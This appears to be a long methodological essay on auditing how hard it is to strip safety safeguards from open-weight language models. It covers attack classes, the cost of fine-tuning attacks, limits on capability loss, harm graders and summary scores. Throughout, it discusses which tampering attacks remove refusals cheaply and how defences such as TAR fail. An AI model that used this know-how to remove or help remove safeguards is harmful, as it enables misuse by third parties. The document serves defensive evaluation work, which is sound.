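In 2026, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reported that safeguards built to resist harmful fine-tuning remain brittle under kinds of tampering that take less effort and need no training. Because an attacker can use whichever method is easiest, strengthening a model against fine-tuning alone may not make its safeguards any harder to remove.

Adding a class of tampering to an audit can lower the measured effort needed to remove safeguards but can't raise it. This makes audits of different breadth hard to compare, because a model tested against three classes has had fewer chances to fail than one tested against eight. It also suggests that testers start with the classes that take the least effort. If one of these succeeds and the model stays useful, they know that removal is easy before running any fine-tuning searches. They should still test the remaining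 classes and report each one separately, since a developer who repairs one weakness needs to know where the next one is.

### A fixed suite or adaptive testing

With a fixed suite, every model faces the same attacks and the same amount of searching, so readers can compare the results. However, developers know the attacks in advance. Casper and colleagues worry that the present lack of common tests encourages developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards, but a common test that never changes would also encourage gaming. Hossain and colleagues showed how this could happen when they tuned one defence against a weakened fine-tuning attack. The attacked Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but the full-strength attack still raised it to at least 0.82. A fixed suite also becomes outdated as researchers discover new attacks.

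In adaptive testing, people who did not build the model look for whatever works against it. The best measurements of how much adaptive testing adds come from prompt attacks. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) compared a fixed set of prompts with an automated attacker that had ten attempts at each harmful request. On two small models, with and without protective software around them, the attacker's success rate was 8 to 40 percentage points higher than the fixed prompts'. Against the best-protected version of Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed prompts succeeded on 9.7% of requests and the adaptive attacker on 45.0%. On one of the two models, testing with the fixed prompts also ranked two defences in the wrong order.

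Most of the rise on Qwen came from repeated attempts. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 41 against the best defence. If tampering works the same way, which Bayoumi and colleagues did not test, a fixed suite that searches over many settings, as TamperBench does, can provide a good part of the benefit of adaptive testing, but it can't produce new kinds of attack.

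Fixed tests can also hide large differences between models. In work by Ma and colleagues, merged versions of a Qwen and a Llama model each complied with no more than 10% of harmful requests in a fixed test. When an attack searched for wording that worked against each model, compliance reached 40% for Qwen but only 12% for Llama.

The results of adaptive testing depend on the testers as well as the model, which makes models hard to compare. If one team strips the safeguards from model A in two days and another team fails to do the same to model B in a week, model B may be tougher, or the second team may be less skilled. Teams cannot resolve this by trying every attack. According to Casper and colleagues, exhaustive testing would require too much computing power, and researchers do not yet know which attack settings are essential and which are redundant.

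### Combining the two

An audit can use both approaches if it keeps their results separate. The fixed part would use a numbered version of a common suite that includes at least one attack from each class. Every model would get the same number of search trials and the same limit on lost usefulness. Anyone comparing two models would use only the results from this part, and only if both models were tested on the same version.

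For the adaptive part, outside testers would get the weights and a fixed amount of time and computing power, and could try any attack they chose. They would also run a few attacks kept secret from the developer. The UK AI Security Institute's secret attack in the study by Che and colleagues is a precedent, although it used prompts rather than tampering. If the secret attacks remove the safeguards with far less effort than any attack in the suite, either the suite has a gap or the developer has fitted the model to it. The release decision should rest on the lower of the two levels of effort.

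Two additions would make the outsiders' results easier to compare. First, each team could also attack a reference model whose safeguards other teams have already removed with a known amount of effort, which would give readers some idea of the team's skill. Second, when outsiders find an attack that works, auditors could add it to the next version of the suite and retest a few older models, so that readers can relate the new figures to the old ones.

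The audit would also need rules on when it should be repeated. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training, model architecture, tool use or how the developer releases the model. Given the quantisation results, each compressed copy a developer publishes should also get its own test.

Cost will limit how much of this is possible for the largest models. Hossain and colleagues ran eight attack searches on each of their small models but only one on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. With a model several times larger, a tester may have to choose between many trials of one attack and a few trials of several. The overlap that Che and colleagues found among attacks is a reason to spread the trials across classes, though the tester could then miss the most damaging setting within each class.

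## How to count the attacker's cost

Testers have not agreed on a unit for the attacker's cost. Casper and colleagues note that some testers count tokens and others count steps, computing power or effort, and list this inconsistency among the problems that current testing toolkits do not fully solve. Testers could also count harmful examples, money, elapsed time, skill or the number of tries.

### Training steps and harmful examples

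A training step adjusts the model's weights once, using one batch of examples. Steps are easy to record, and they show how long a safeguard lasts under one fixed attack. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps each and tested them every 100 steps. They argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

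The number of training steps alone isn't enough to work out how much data an attack used, because batch size and example length vary. For instance, 500 steps use 4,000 examples with a batch size of 8 and 32,000 with a batch size of 64. Dahlgren and Muhamed publish both settings, so a reader can work out that their 500 steps covered at most about 8.2 million tokens.

Researchers already confuse training examples with training steps. In a summary of work on new defences, Casper and colleagues give a figure of thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint of that summary but give the figure in steps. With eight examples in a batch, 10,000 examples make only 1,250 steps.

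The content of the training data also matters. Hossain and colleagues tuned defences using a weakened attack that ran for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. Sixty-four steps on purely harmful data would be a much harsher test.

The interval between tests can also distort the step count. Dombrowski and colleagues found that ten steps were enough to make the smallest Llama comply with most biology requests. A tester who first checked at step 100 would have recorded ten times as many. Some attacks, such as the training-free tampering in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, involve no steps. Step counts also aren't comparable across model sizes, because a step on a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 400 times as much computation as the same step on a 1-billion-parameter one.

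Counting harmful examples shows how much material the attacker has to find or write. This number can be small even for a large model. Hossain and colleagues needed 64 examples for their successful attack on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a separate comparison, increasing the number of examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best attacks' scores only from about 0.63 to about 0.70, and the models lost similar amounts of ability in both cases.

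The number of training examples is a better measure than the number of training steps for comparing models of different sizes, because an attacker can use the same dataset on any model. But the count is misleading when some examples are harder to obtain than others. An attacker can download a general set of harmful questions and answers for free, while a specialist might need hours to write one accurate example on a technical subject.

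### Compute and money

Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations. For ordinary training, a common rule of thumb is:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. By this rule, training on 8.2 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2 × 10¹⁹ for a 405-billion-parameter one. Compute therefore reflects the extra work that a larger model needs, which steps and examples leave out.

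Measuring the attacker's cost in compute leaves out the hardware the attacker needs. A very large model has to be spread over dozens of chips just to fit in memory, so an attacker needs access to all of them at once, however short the training is. Compute also leaves out the attacker's own work and the cost of the data, so an attack that needs no training looks almost free even if an expert spent weeks devising it.

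An auditor can convert all of these to dollars and add them up. If a rented chip performs 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour for $2 (round figures for illustration), the training above costs about $0.80 for the smaller model and $40 for the larger. Dollars are a good unit for comparing models of different sizes because an attacker's budget is the same whichever model they choose.

Money is an imperfect measure of the attacker's cost because prices differ between places and change over time. Some attackers use a university's computers or stolen accounts, and hobbyists don't charge for their time. A tester who reports a price should therefore also publish the chip-hours and working hours behind it, so that others can recalculate it with their own prices.

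### Time and skill

Elapsed time matters if a safeguard is meant to delay misuse. But a job of 20 chip-hours takes 20 hours on one chip and, if it divides evenly, one hour on 20 chips, so times for models of different sizes are comparable only if the tester uses the same hardware for each. Preparing data and correcting mistakes may also take much of the time, and more chips won't speed up that work, so testers should record the hours people work separately from computing hours.

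Skill is the hardest of these to count, and it depends on the available tools as much as on the model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of altered models on Hugging Face and GitHub, says that removing refusals required working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when a public program automated the job. Larger models still require more skill because the attacker has to coordinate many chips.

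Evaluators of smartcards, the chips in bank cards and passports, have long had to measure skill and time on one scale. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), part of a collection of European guidance on security certification, has them assign points to an attack for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, shows how the totals translate into ratings. A total of 16 to 20 points means the product resists attackers with "basic" potential, and 25 to 30 means it resists those with "moderate" potential.

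A points system like this would let an audit include skill without assigning it a dollar value. Two of the factors would be unnecessary for an open-weight model, because every attacker has complete knowledge of the weights and unlimited access to them. But the points for each remaining factor would be a matter of judgement, and a reader can't convert a total of 22 back into hours or dollars.

### The cost of searching

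Most attacks fail on the first attempt. Suppose one fine-tuning run costs $50, and a tester tries 40 settings to find one that removes the safeguards and leaves the model useful. Finding that setting cost $2,000, not $50. At the same price, the 320 fine-tuning runs that Hossain and colleagues made on each model would cost $16,000, not including the tests of harm and ability after every run.

The smartcard guidance deals with the same problem by scoring two phases of an attack, identification (finding it) and exploitation (repeating it), and adding the scores. Repeating an attack can be far easier than finding it, for example once someone has published a script. Common Criteria, the international standard behind these schemes, later merged the phases, but Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* kept them separate because the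 people who rely on its certificates need both scores to manage their risks.

An audit of an open-weight model should also separate the cost of a successful run from the total cost of the search. Its main figure should be the cost of the cheapest successful run, $50 in the example, because that is what anyone who learns the right settings will pay. The search total is less suitable because it depends on how thorough the tester was. A tester who ran 400 trials instead of 40 would report $20,000 instead of $2,000, making the model look ten times tougher only because the audit was more thorough.

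An audit report should give the number of tries and the share that succeeded alongside the cost of the best run. Suppose each run costs $50, and 36 of 40 random settings work on model A but only one of 40 works on model B. An attacker who picks settings at random needs 1/p tries on average, where p is the share of settings that work, and would therefore spend about $56 on model A and $2,000 on model B.

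One success in 40 is weak evidence about that share. The true share could plausibly be as high as 13%, in which case an attacker would need about eight tries and $400. Automatic searches complicate the estimate further because they use earlier results to choose each new setting, so they tend to find a good one sooner than random guessing would. Hossain and colleagues suggest another rough guide, the average harm score across all hostile attacks. If nearly every kind of attack does serious damage, an attacker won't have to search for long.

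The number of tries means the same thing for small and large models, but each try costs more on a large model, so the count is useful only alongside the cost per try.

### When one person shares the result

All of these figures describe the first person to remove the safeguards. Other people may never have to do it, and this is the most serious objection to measuring removal cost at all. The argument goes like this:

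1. Someone who can afford to remove the safeguards will do it.
2. That person will publish the altered weights.
3. Copies will remain available whatever the developer does.
4. Other people can run a copy and get the same dangerous help as if they had removed the safeguards themselves.
5. So everyone after the first person pays only for a download, and the removal cost hardly affects how many people can misuse the model.

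The first two premises are well supported. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, from at least 1,055 accounts, whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Small models are the most popular targets, and 41% of the altered models and their copies have 3 to 8 billion parameters. But large size offers little protection. The altered DeepSeek model in the Prime Intellect incident was also publicly available.

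The third premise is also well supported. Other accounts had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, usually in a compressed form that runs on ordinary computers. Only 24% of the accounts that produced originals also redistributed models, so most copies are held by people who had no part in making the originals. Those copies remain if Hugging Face deletes the original.

On the fourth premise, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 altered models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Spread over that many downloads, a $2,000 search costs about 13 cents per download. The average overstates how many people a typical model reaches, because a few models are very popular (the tenth most popular had about 2.6 million downloads) and one person can download a model many times. But even for a model with 100 downloads, the search would cost only $20 per download.

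People are also building software on these copies. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an altered model, and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the program that automated removal appeared, when ready-made copies were becoming easier to install. We would expect this if the objection is right, because the cost of removal matters only to the few people who make the copies, while everyone else needs a copy that is easy to install.

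A safeguard that takes longer to remove delays the first altered copy and gives defenders more time to prepare. Requiring more money or compute doesn't by itself cause delay, because an attacker can run 40 one-hour tries at the same time. Only slow human work or long training that can't be split up would cause much delay, and removing current safeguards takes little of either. 10a Labs describes one account that altered models from 72 families in 79 days. A safeguard that took a skilled team six months to remove would be worth having, but an audit would have to measure that time directly.

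Another reply, in line with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that making safeguards harder to remove excludes unskilled people. This matters while no altered copy is public, and it may also affect who makes the copies. Of the accounts that produced altered models, 61% published only one, and greater difficulty would probably discourage many of them. But 22 accounts made 31% of the originals, and these persistent producers would be harder to deter.

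Higher costs might weaken the second premise as well. A hobbyist who spends $50 has little reason to keep the result private, but a criminal group that spends $1 million may prefer to. Nobody knows whether this would happen, since no widely used model has had safeguards that expensive to remove. In one case from 10a Labs that suggests otherwise, a commercial AI service commissioned an altered model from a well-known producer, and other people then redistributed it 73 times on Hugging Face.

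The reply from specialised data is stronger. Most public copies have had their refusals removed, but this doesn't add knowledge the model lacked. If the developer filtered a dangerous subject out of the pre-training data, such a copy is of limited use for that subject, so the fourth premise fails. People with the private expert data to train the subject back in may have reasons not to publish the resulting model.

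A single such person could still publish a trained copy, and nobody else would need the data because the copy would include what the model had learned. It is also still unclear how hard the data is to obtain. This reply therefore applies to missing knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, and does not support safeguards based on refusal.

As the objection shows, removal cost is a bad estimate of how many people could misuse a model, but it still helps predict whether and how soon a public copy without safeguards will appear. If an audit finds that removal costs $50, the developer should assume that such a copy will be available almost immediately and judge the release as if the model had no refusals.

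### Choosing a budget

An audit has to stop somewhere, and the attack budget sets that point. One approach is to begin with the attackers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), several companies already do this kind of threat modelling for cyberattacks, working out how different actors might use AI to cause harm. An audit could turn such actors into budgets. The figures in this table are invented to show the format:

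| Attacker | Skill | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Can follow public instructions | $100 | A weekend |
| Skilled individual | Has fine-tuned models before | $5,000 | A month |
| Funded group | Has experts in AI and in the dangerous subject | $1 million | A year |

Profiles make a result easy to understand and show why the share of successful tries matters. At $50 a run, the novice can afford two tries and the skilled individual 100. With random settings, the novice would have about a 99% chance of success against model A and 5% against model B. The skilled individual would have a 92% chance even against model B. A test that covers only the novice could make model B look safe when thousands of other people could remove its safeguards.

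The drawback is that someone has to choose the numbers, and a developer could choose low ones. Profiles can also overlap, since a novice can hire a skilled individual or download their work. OpenAI avoided this problem in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by simulating an attacker close to the funded group, but testing only at that level cannot show whether a novice would also have succeeded.

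A second approach sets the budget as a share of the original training compute, following Henderson and colleagues' idea that misusing a released model should cost as much as starting from scratch. Under the rule of thumb above, the number of parameters cancels out, so the share is the number of tokens in the attack divided by the number in the original training. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, an attack with 8.2 million tokens uses less than a millionth of the original compute.

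This ratio shows how far a defence is from Henderson and colleagues' ideal, but it poorly reflects real attackers' budgets, which don't depend on how much the developer spent on training. One per cent of the training cost would be $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, but only $1,000 for one that cost $100,000.

The best choice is usually a full curve, which shows the greatest harm found at every budget up to the tester's limit. Readers can then look up the budget of the attacker that concerns them. Most of the curve can come from runs the audit already includes, if the tester records the cost and result of each trial and, as Dahlgren and Muhamed did, tests the model at several points during training. They found that models sometimes recover temporarily during an attack, but an attacker can save the weights at the most harmful point and stop.

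A curve made this way may understate what an attacker can do with a small budget, because the best 100-step attack may differ from the first 100 steps of an attack designed for 1,000. The tester should therefore run some short attacks as well, and can then mark the profiles on the curve, using the largest one as the limit of the search.

### Why a fixed budget ages

In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish put the cost of removing the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at under $200. Any such price goes out of date as computing gets cheaper. Suppose an audit assumes the attacker can spend $1,000, the cheapest successful attack takes $1,600 of computing, and the price of computing halves every two years. The model passes at release, but the attack will fit the budget about 16 months later, and the developer cannot recall weights that are already public.

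Skill requirements can fall much faster than that. Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but had become far more accessible in recent months. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 altered originals a month in the 22 months before the automated program appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

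The program caused only part of the increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. The remaining originals, roughly 155 a month, were still well above the earlier average. Interest was already growing, as *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that the number of newly created altered models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Even so, an audit from October 2025 that assumed an attacker needed specialist knowledge would have been wrong about this kind of attack a month later.

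AI agents that write and run code are likely to reduce the attacker's cost further. Searching for a good attack is repetitive, and each attempt can be scored automatically for harm and usefulness, so the job suits an agent well. An agent can replace much of the skilled work of setting up runs, fixing errors and choosing what to try next, but it doesn't make the chips cheaper. Estimates of working hours and expertise will therefore probably go out of date sooner than estimates of compute.

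Auditors can allow for some of this by dating every price, publishing the quantities behind it, and giving their simulated attacker the best agents and public tools available at the time. They can also base the budget on what an attacker could afford over the years people will use the model, rather than on the day of release. For a model that people will still be running in three years, that means extending the curve well beyond what a novice could pay today.

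## How much capability the attack may destroy

An attack that removes a model's refusals can also damage its abilities, so the model may comply with dangerous requests but give useless answers. *A Few Steps Further* therefore counts an attack as successful only if the model answers harmful requests and its loss of general capability stays within an allowed penalty, d. Setting d too high makes the safeguards look easier to remove than they are, because the audit then counts attacks that leave the model broken, while setting it too low excludes attacks that would satisfy a real attacker.

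### TamperBench's 10% limit

Hossain and colleagues measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects, with ten options per question. Qwen3-8B scored 59% before tampering, so under the 10% limit it had to score at least 53% afterward.

With a looser limit of 20%, harm scores rose further, most clearly in Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. With no limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced by full fine-tuning scored 18% on the exam. Random guessing would score about 10%, so this model had lost more than four-fifths of its lead over guessing.

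It is a little surprising that such a model scored highest in the search, because StrongREJECT, the harm measure, penalizes vague or unconvincing answers. Apparently a model can still give specific, convincing answers after it has lost most of its ability to answer exam questions correctly. Hossain and colleagues think models this damaged are unlikely to help an attacker in practice.

The limit is imprecise. To save computing, the researchers used only 560 of the exam's questions. A score of 59% on 560 questions has a margin of error of about four points either way, and the limit allows a fall of about six points. Using the same questions before and after the attack removes some of the random error, but an attack near the limit can still pass or fail by chance, and trying 40 settings makes it more likely that at least one will. The researchers also searched only for harm and applied the limit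 afterwards. They may therefore have tried few settings that do slightly less harm but much less damage to capability, so the harm scores under the limit could be somewhat low.

### What one exam can stand for

Hossain and colleagues ran other tests on 48 combinations of model and attack to check whether MMLU-Pro represents general ability. The MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10% in 28 of the combinations. Scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and one coding test also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of those 28, depending on the test.

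This shows that an attack that breaks the limit on MMLU-Pro would probably break it on those tests too. An attack that stays within the limit on MMLU-Pro could still break it on other tests, which matters more because only attacks within the limit count towards the result.

The match with MMLU-Pro was worse for the subjects that worry people most. Scores on WMDP, an exam on knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks, tended to fall when MMLU-Pro scores did, but by less. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, did not correlate with MMLU-Pro scores. A general exam is a reasonable check that a model still works, but a poor guide to whether it can still do laboratory biology.

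### Defence cost

A model can also lose ability when the developer adds the safeguard, before anyone attacks it. This loss affects every user, while the capability penalty affects only people who tamper with the model.

Capability lost to the attack is easy to confuse with capability lost to the defence in the results for TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering. Hossain and colleagues tested a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model that TAR's developers had published. Before any attack, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from the answer format. MMLU-Pro requires a letter, and the TAR model gave none in 22% of its responses, often writing out one of the options instead. Hossain and colleagues attribute eight points of the drop to this in their main text, but when a language model regraded the answers by their content, the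 score rose by only six points, to 24%. Either way, most of the gap reflected lost capability. TAR's developers had also reported a fall from 67.3% to 54.7% on MMLU, an older exam.

A defence that lowers a model's capability before release distorts the audit, because the limit on capability loss is relative to the model as released. A tampered TAR model needs to score only about 0.16 to stay within 10% of its starting score, while a tampered undefended model needs about 0.41. The audit would therefore accept a tampered TAR model that scored 0.17 but reject a tampered undefended model that scored 0.38. TAR lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12, and its model refused more often after tampering (38% of the time, compared with 10%), so the defence had some effect. But some of the drop in harm score may have occurred because a less capable model writes worse answers.

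Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, did worse. They cut the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama models from around 0.4 to between 0.07 and 0.09, slightly below random guessing, and the average harm score after attacks was still at least 0.70. Many of the answers copied an example from the prompt. Ordinary training on CTRL's data produced the same behaviour, so the cause in that case was probably the training data or settings rather than the defence method. A 10% limit on capability loss means almost nothing when the starting score is this low.

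An audit should publish the model's exam scores without the defence, with the defence, and after the attack. If the defence makes safeguards harder to remove by making the model much worse, the developer could have released a smaller model instead.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, separated the two losses by experiment. They made Llama models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and then used eight kinds of attack, mostly prompts, to get past the refusals. For the answers that came back, they calculated:

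jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) ÷ original accuracy

The most damaging attack cut a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics by more than 90%. Telling the model to ignore its instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy, so the attack caused the whole loss. Fine-tuning also left accuracy largely intact. How often an attack got an answer did not predict how good the answers were. On mathematics problems reworded to sound dangerous, some attacks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

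The same design would suit a tampering audit, because the tester can check every answer without handling dangerous material. But refusals added for an experiment may respond differently to tampering than refusals the developer trained in.

A defence can also damage a narrow set of skills that a general exam doesn't cover. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried to delete a model's ability to program in Perl, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, while keeping its Python and Bash. They allowed the success rate in Python and in Bash to fall by at most ten percentage points each, but one method lowered the Bash rate by 20 to 25 points. For a developer who removes dangerous biology, the equivalent test would cover closely related harmless biology.

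### When general and dangerous ability come apart

An attacker who wants help with a pathogen doesn't need the model to retain unrelated knowledge, such as philosophy. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models, trivia scores typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, but scores on the WMDP biology exam hardly changed. A limit on how far trivia scores may fall can therefore exclude attacks that leave the dangerous knowledge intact.

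However, the exam may overstate how much capability the tampered models keep. Multiple-choice scores measure what a model knows but not how well it can explain it. A model that writes worse answers about trivia probably writes worse answers about pathogens too. The tester should apply the limit on capability loss to written answers in the dangerous subject, or in a harmless subject close to it.

A tampered model can also pass a general exam and still be useless for the dangerous task. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence meant to make a model that has lost its refusals comply but get the dangerous details wrong. In a test on a 14-billion-parameter model, the attacked model's answers stated 52% of the critical elements correctly without the defence and 16% with it. A harm score that counts compliance would rate both versions as fully compromised.

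### Ability that comes back

Some defences are designed to make a model lose its abilities if someone trains it on harmful material. *CTRAP* (2025) aims to make the model repeat a single word, whatever the input. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) built a defence with a similar aim in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. Under their strongest attack, a Llama 2 model with this defence fell from an average of about 51% on four ability tests to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of them.

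Whether an attack counts as successful depends on how much of the model's ability it may destroy. Wang and colleagues treat a model as compromised if its harm score is above 10% and its ability score is above 30%. This lets the attacker destroy about two-fifths of the model's ability, while TamperBench would allow a tenth. No attack in their main comparison met both conditions. But in a separate test using harmful material from categories the defence had not trained on, the mildest attack left a harm score of 11.7% and an ability score of 49.7%, just enough to count as a compromise under their definition. The same attack left the undefended model with a harm score of 27.1%, so the defence still helped.

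An attacker can also look for settings that avoid a collapse in capability. *SDD* (2025) presents a defence that is meant to degrade a model's general ability under harmful fine-tuning. In Hossain and colleagues' attack search, the defended model's average harm score was within 0.04 of the undefended model's for both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A tester who had tried only one harsh attack might have seen the model break and concluded that the defence worked.

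Further training may also repair a damaged model. Proud and Fram found that only edits confined to a single layer reliably removed much of the Perl skill while staying within the damage limits. All five models edited this way regained at least half of the lost performance after training on eight examples. Wang and colleagues, however, report that their collapsed models are extremely hard to restore. Similarly, in *Fool's Gold*, up to 3,000 steps of training on correct, harmless material left the share of correct critical elements at 16%, though the test covered only one model and one training method. It would be unsafe to assume either result for a new defence.

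If an attack removes a model's refusals but damages its abilities more than the audit allows, the tester should check whether ordinary training can restore those abilities, and include that training in the attack's cost. Otherwise an audit could reject a $50 attack for doing too much damage when another $10 of training would have repaired the model.

The test method can also cause a low score. In some of Proud and Fram's models, edits meant to erase facts about geography cut accuracy on one type of question to between 47% and 60%, but yes-or-no questions still revealed the right answer every time. Rounding can also lower scores, because developers usually publish weights at a lower numerical precision than they use in training, which can erase small changes. After the gentlest retraining in one experiment, rounding wiped out about 82% of the Perl ability that the model had regained, though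 with a wide margin of error. After stronger retraining, almost all of the regained ability survived rounding. Testers should measure ability in each form of the weights that an attacker might run, and with more than one type of question.

### What the harm score measures

The StrongREJECT score that Souly and colleagues designed combines three judgements by a language model acting as grader:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

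"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The grader marks specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the formula rescales both to a 0–1 scale. An answer with 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 0.88.

The StrongREJECT grader is much more accurate than counting refusals. Souly and colleagues compared automatic graders with the median rating of five hired labellers on 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, a program that looked for refusal phrases and treated every other response as a success overstated harm by 0.48 on average. The StrongREJECT grader was off by 0.01 on average, although its typical error was about 0.2 on responses that the labellers considered at least partly harmful.

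None of the grader's three marks measures correctness. Under the instructions reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the grader must comment on errors in the answer and choose the higher mark when unsure. Its agreement with human labellers doesn't show that high-scoring answers are correct, since people without specialist training can also find a wrong answer convincing. Wrong answers like those in *Fool's Gold* could therefore score well.

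Scores also depend on the grader. Souly and colleagues also trained a small model that predicts the scores and can run on researchers' own computers. When Hossain and colleagues switched to that version, the average score after hostile attacks fell from 0.76 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.85 to 0.76 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The comparisons between chat and base models were much the same, but a release rule with a fixed threshold of, say, 0.7 would have given opposite results for Qwen3-4B, so an audit has to name the grader and its version.

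### From compliance to real-world help

Even a correct answer may not help anyone do harm. The StrongREJECT questions are easy to research online, so a model that answers them all has shown only willingness and basic competence. Three other kinds of evidence would help an audit estimate how much the model could help someone do harm in practice.

Domain exams such as WMDP test whether a model has relevant knowledge. They are inexpensive and repeatable, but choosing the right option is much easier than planning a task and noticing when it goes wrong.

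Expert marking of written answers is harder to pass. Specialists list in advance what a correct answer must contain, and the score is the share of those points that the model gets right, similar to the measure in *Fool's Gold*. The questions and marking scheme would have to stay confidential. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training. A tester could then compare the attacked model with that version to see how much dangerous ability the attack preserved.

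A human uplift study directly measures how much a tampered model helps people. Some volunteers attempt a task with the model and others with only their usual resources, and the researchers compare how far each group gets. The comparison can reveal that a fluent model misleads novices, or that a mediocre one helps them past the step where most people give up. These studies are slow and expensive, and they have to use a harmless substitute task because asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical. An attack search produces hundreds of tampered models, too many to test this way, so it makes more sense to search with a quick automatic score and then put the few most dangerous models through expert marking and perhaps one human study.

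### Why any single percentage is arbitrary

The 10% limit in TamperBench's rule is arbitrary, since a strong model can lose far more of its ability and still be useful. If a model scores 85% on MMLU-Pro and an attack destroys 30% of its ability, it still scores about 60%, slightly more than an undamaged Qwen3-8B. The rule would exclude that attack, even though it would leave the attacker with a better model than many that people download today.

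Allowing a 10% loss may be too generous for long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes the whole task about 60% of the time. If tampering lowers its accuracy to 90% per step, a loss of about 5%, it completes the task about 35% of the time. The attack has reduced the completion rate by about two-fifths, but scores on a short-question exam would drop only slightly.

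An absolute floor, such as the lowest score at which a model gives meaningful help with a dangerous task, would be easier to justify than a percentage. But nobody has established where that floor is, and it would differ between subjects.

Until someone does, testers can report harm at several limits. The figures in this table are invented:

| Most ability the attack may destroy | Harm score, model A | Harm score, model B |
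|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| No limit | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Removing model A's safeguards does almost no damage to its capabilities, so its result hardly depends on how much capability loss the audit allows. An audit that used only the 10% limit would make model B look far safer, but an attacker willing to give up 20% of model B's capability would get nearly the same result from both models. Whether model B is safer then depends on what it can still do after that loss, which the tester can check by giving the attacked model a test marked by experts.

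The extra rows need little more computing if the tester has recorded harm and ability for every trial. The strictest rows need some trials of their own, because a search that maximizes only harm will rarely try the mild settings that pass a 5% limit. Where the harm score jumps between two limits, as it does for model B between 10% and 20%, the tester should also run more trials in that range, because a slightly better attack might achieve the higher score within the stricter limit.

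## Summary scores and what the audit should report

The tests give the auditor a harm score for each combination of budget and capability penalty. People comparing models will want a single number. Researchers have calculated one in several ways, and two reasonable methods can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

### Four kinds of summary

The simplest summary is the harm score at the end of one attack of fixed length. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how long the safeguards lasted and can miss a higher score earlier in the attack.

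Testers who run several attacks can report the worst result or the average. Hossain and colleagues report both for TamperBench and use the average as a rough guide to how long an attacker would have to search.

Averages are easy to distort. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR, a defence whose developers had reported its mean result over 28 simulated attacks. Twenty of the 28 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings, and only two were of the type that most clearly broke the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge at 25%, the score expected from guessing, and two raise it to 60%. The average is 27.5%, even though a real attacker would use one of the two attacks that worked. Adding more failed variants would bring the average even closer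 to 25%.

A summary score also depends on the mix of attacks it covers. In TamperBench, a defence called CRL lowered the average harm score after ordinary fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but left the average after hostile attacks at 0.85. An average over both groups would fall, which would hide the lack of improvement against hostile attacks.

If the tester checks the model at several points during an attack, the results form a curve, and the area under it can serve as a score. A safeguard that lasts longer gets a larger area. TamperTest uses this method.

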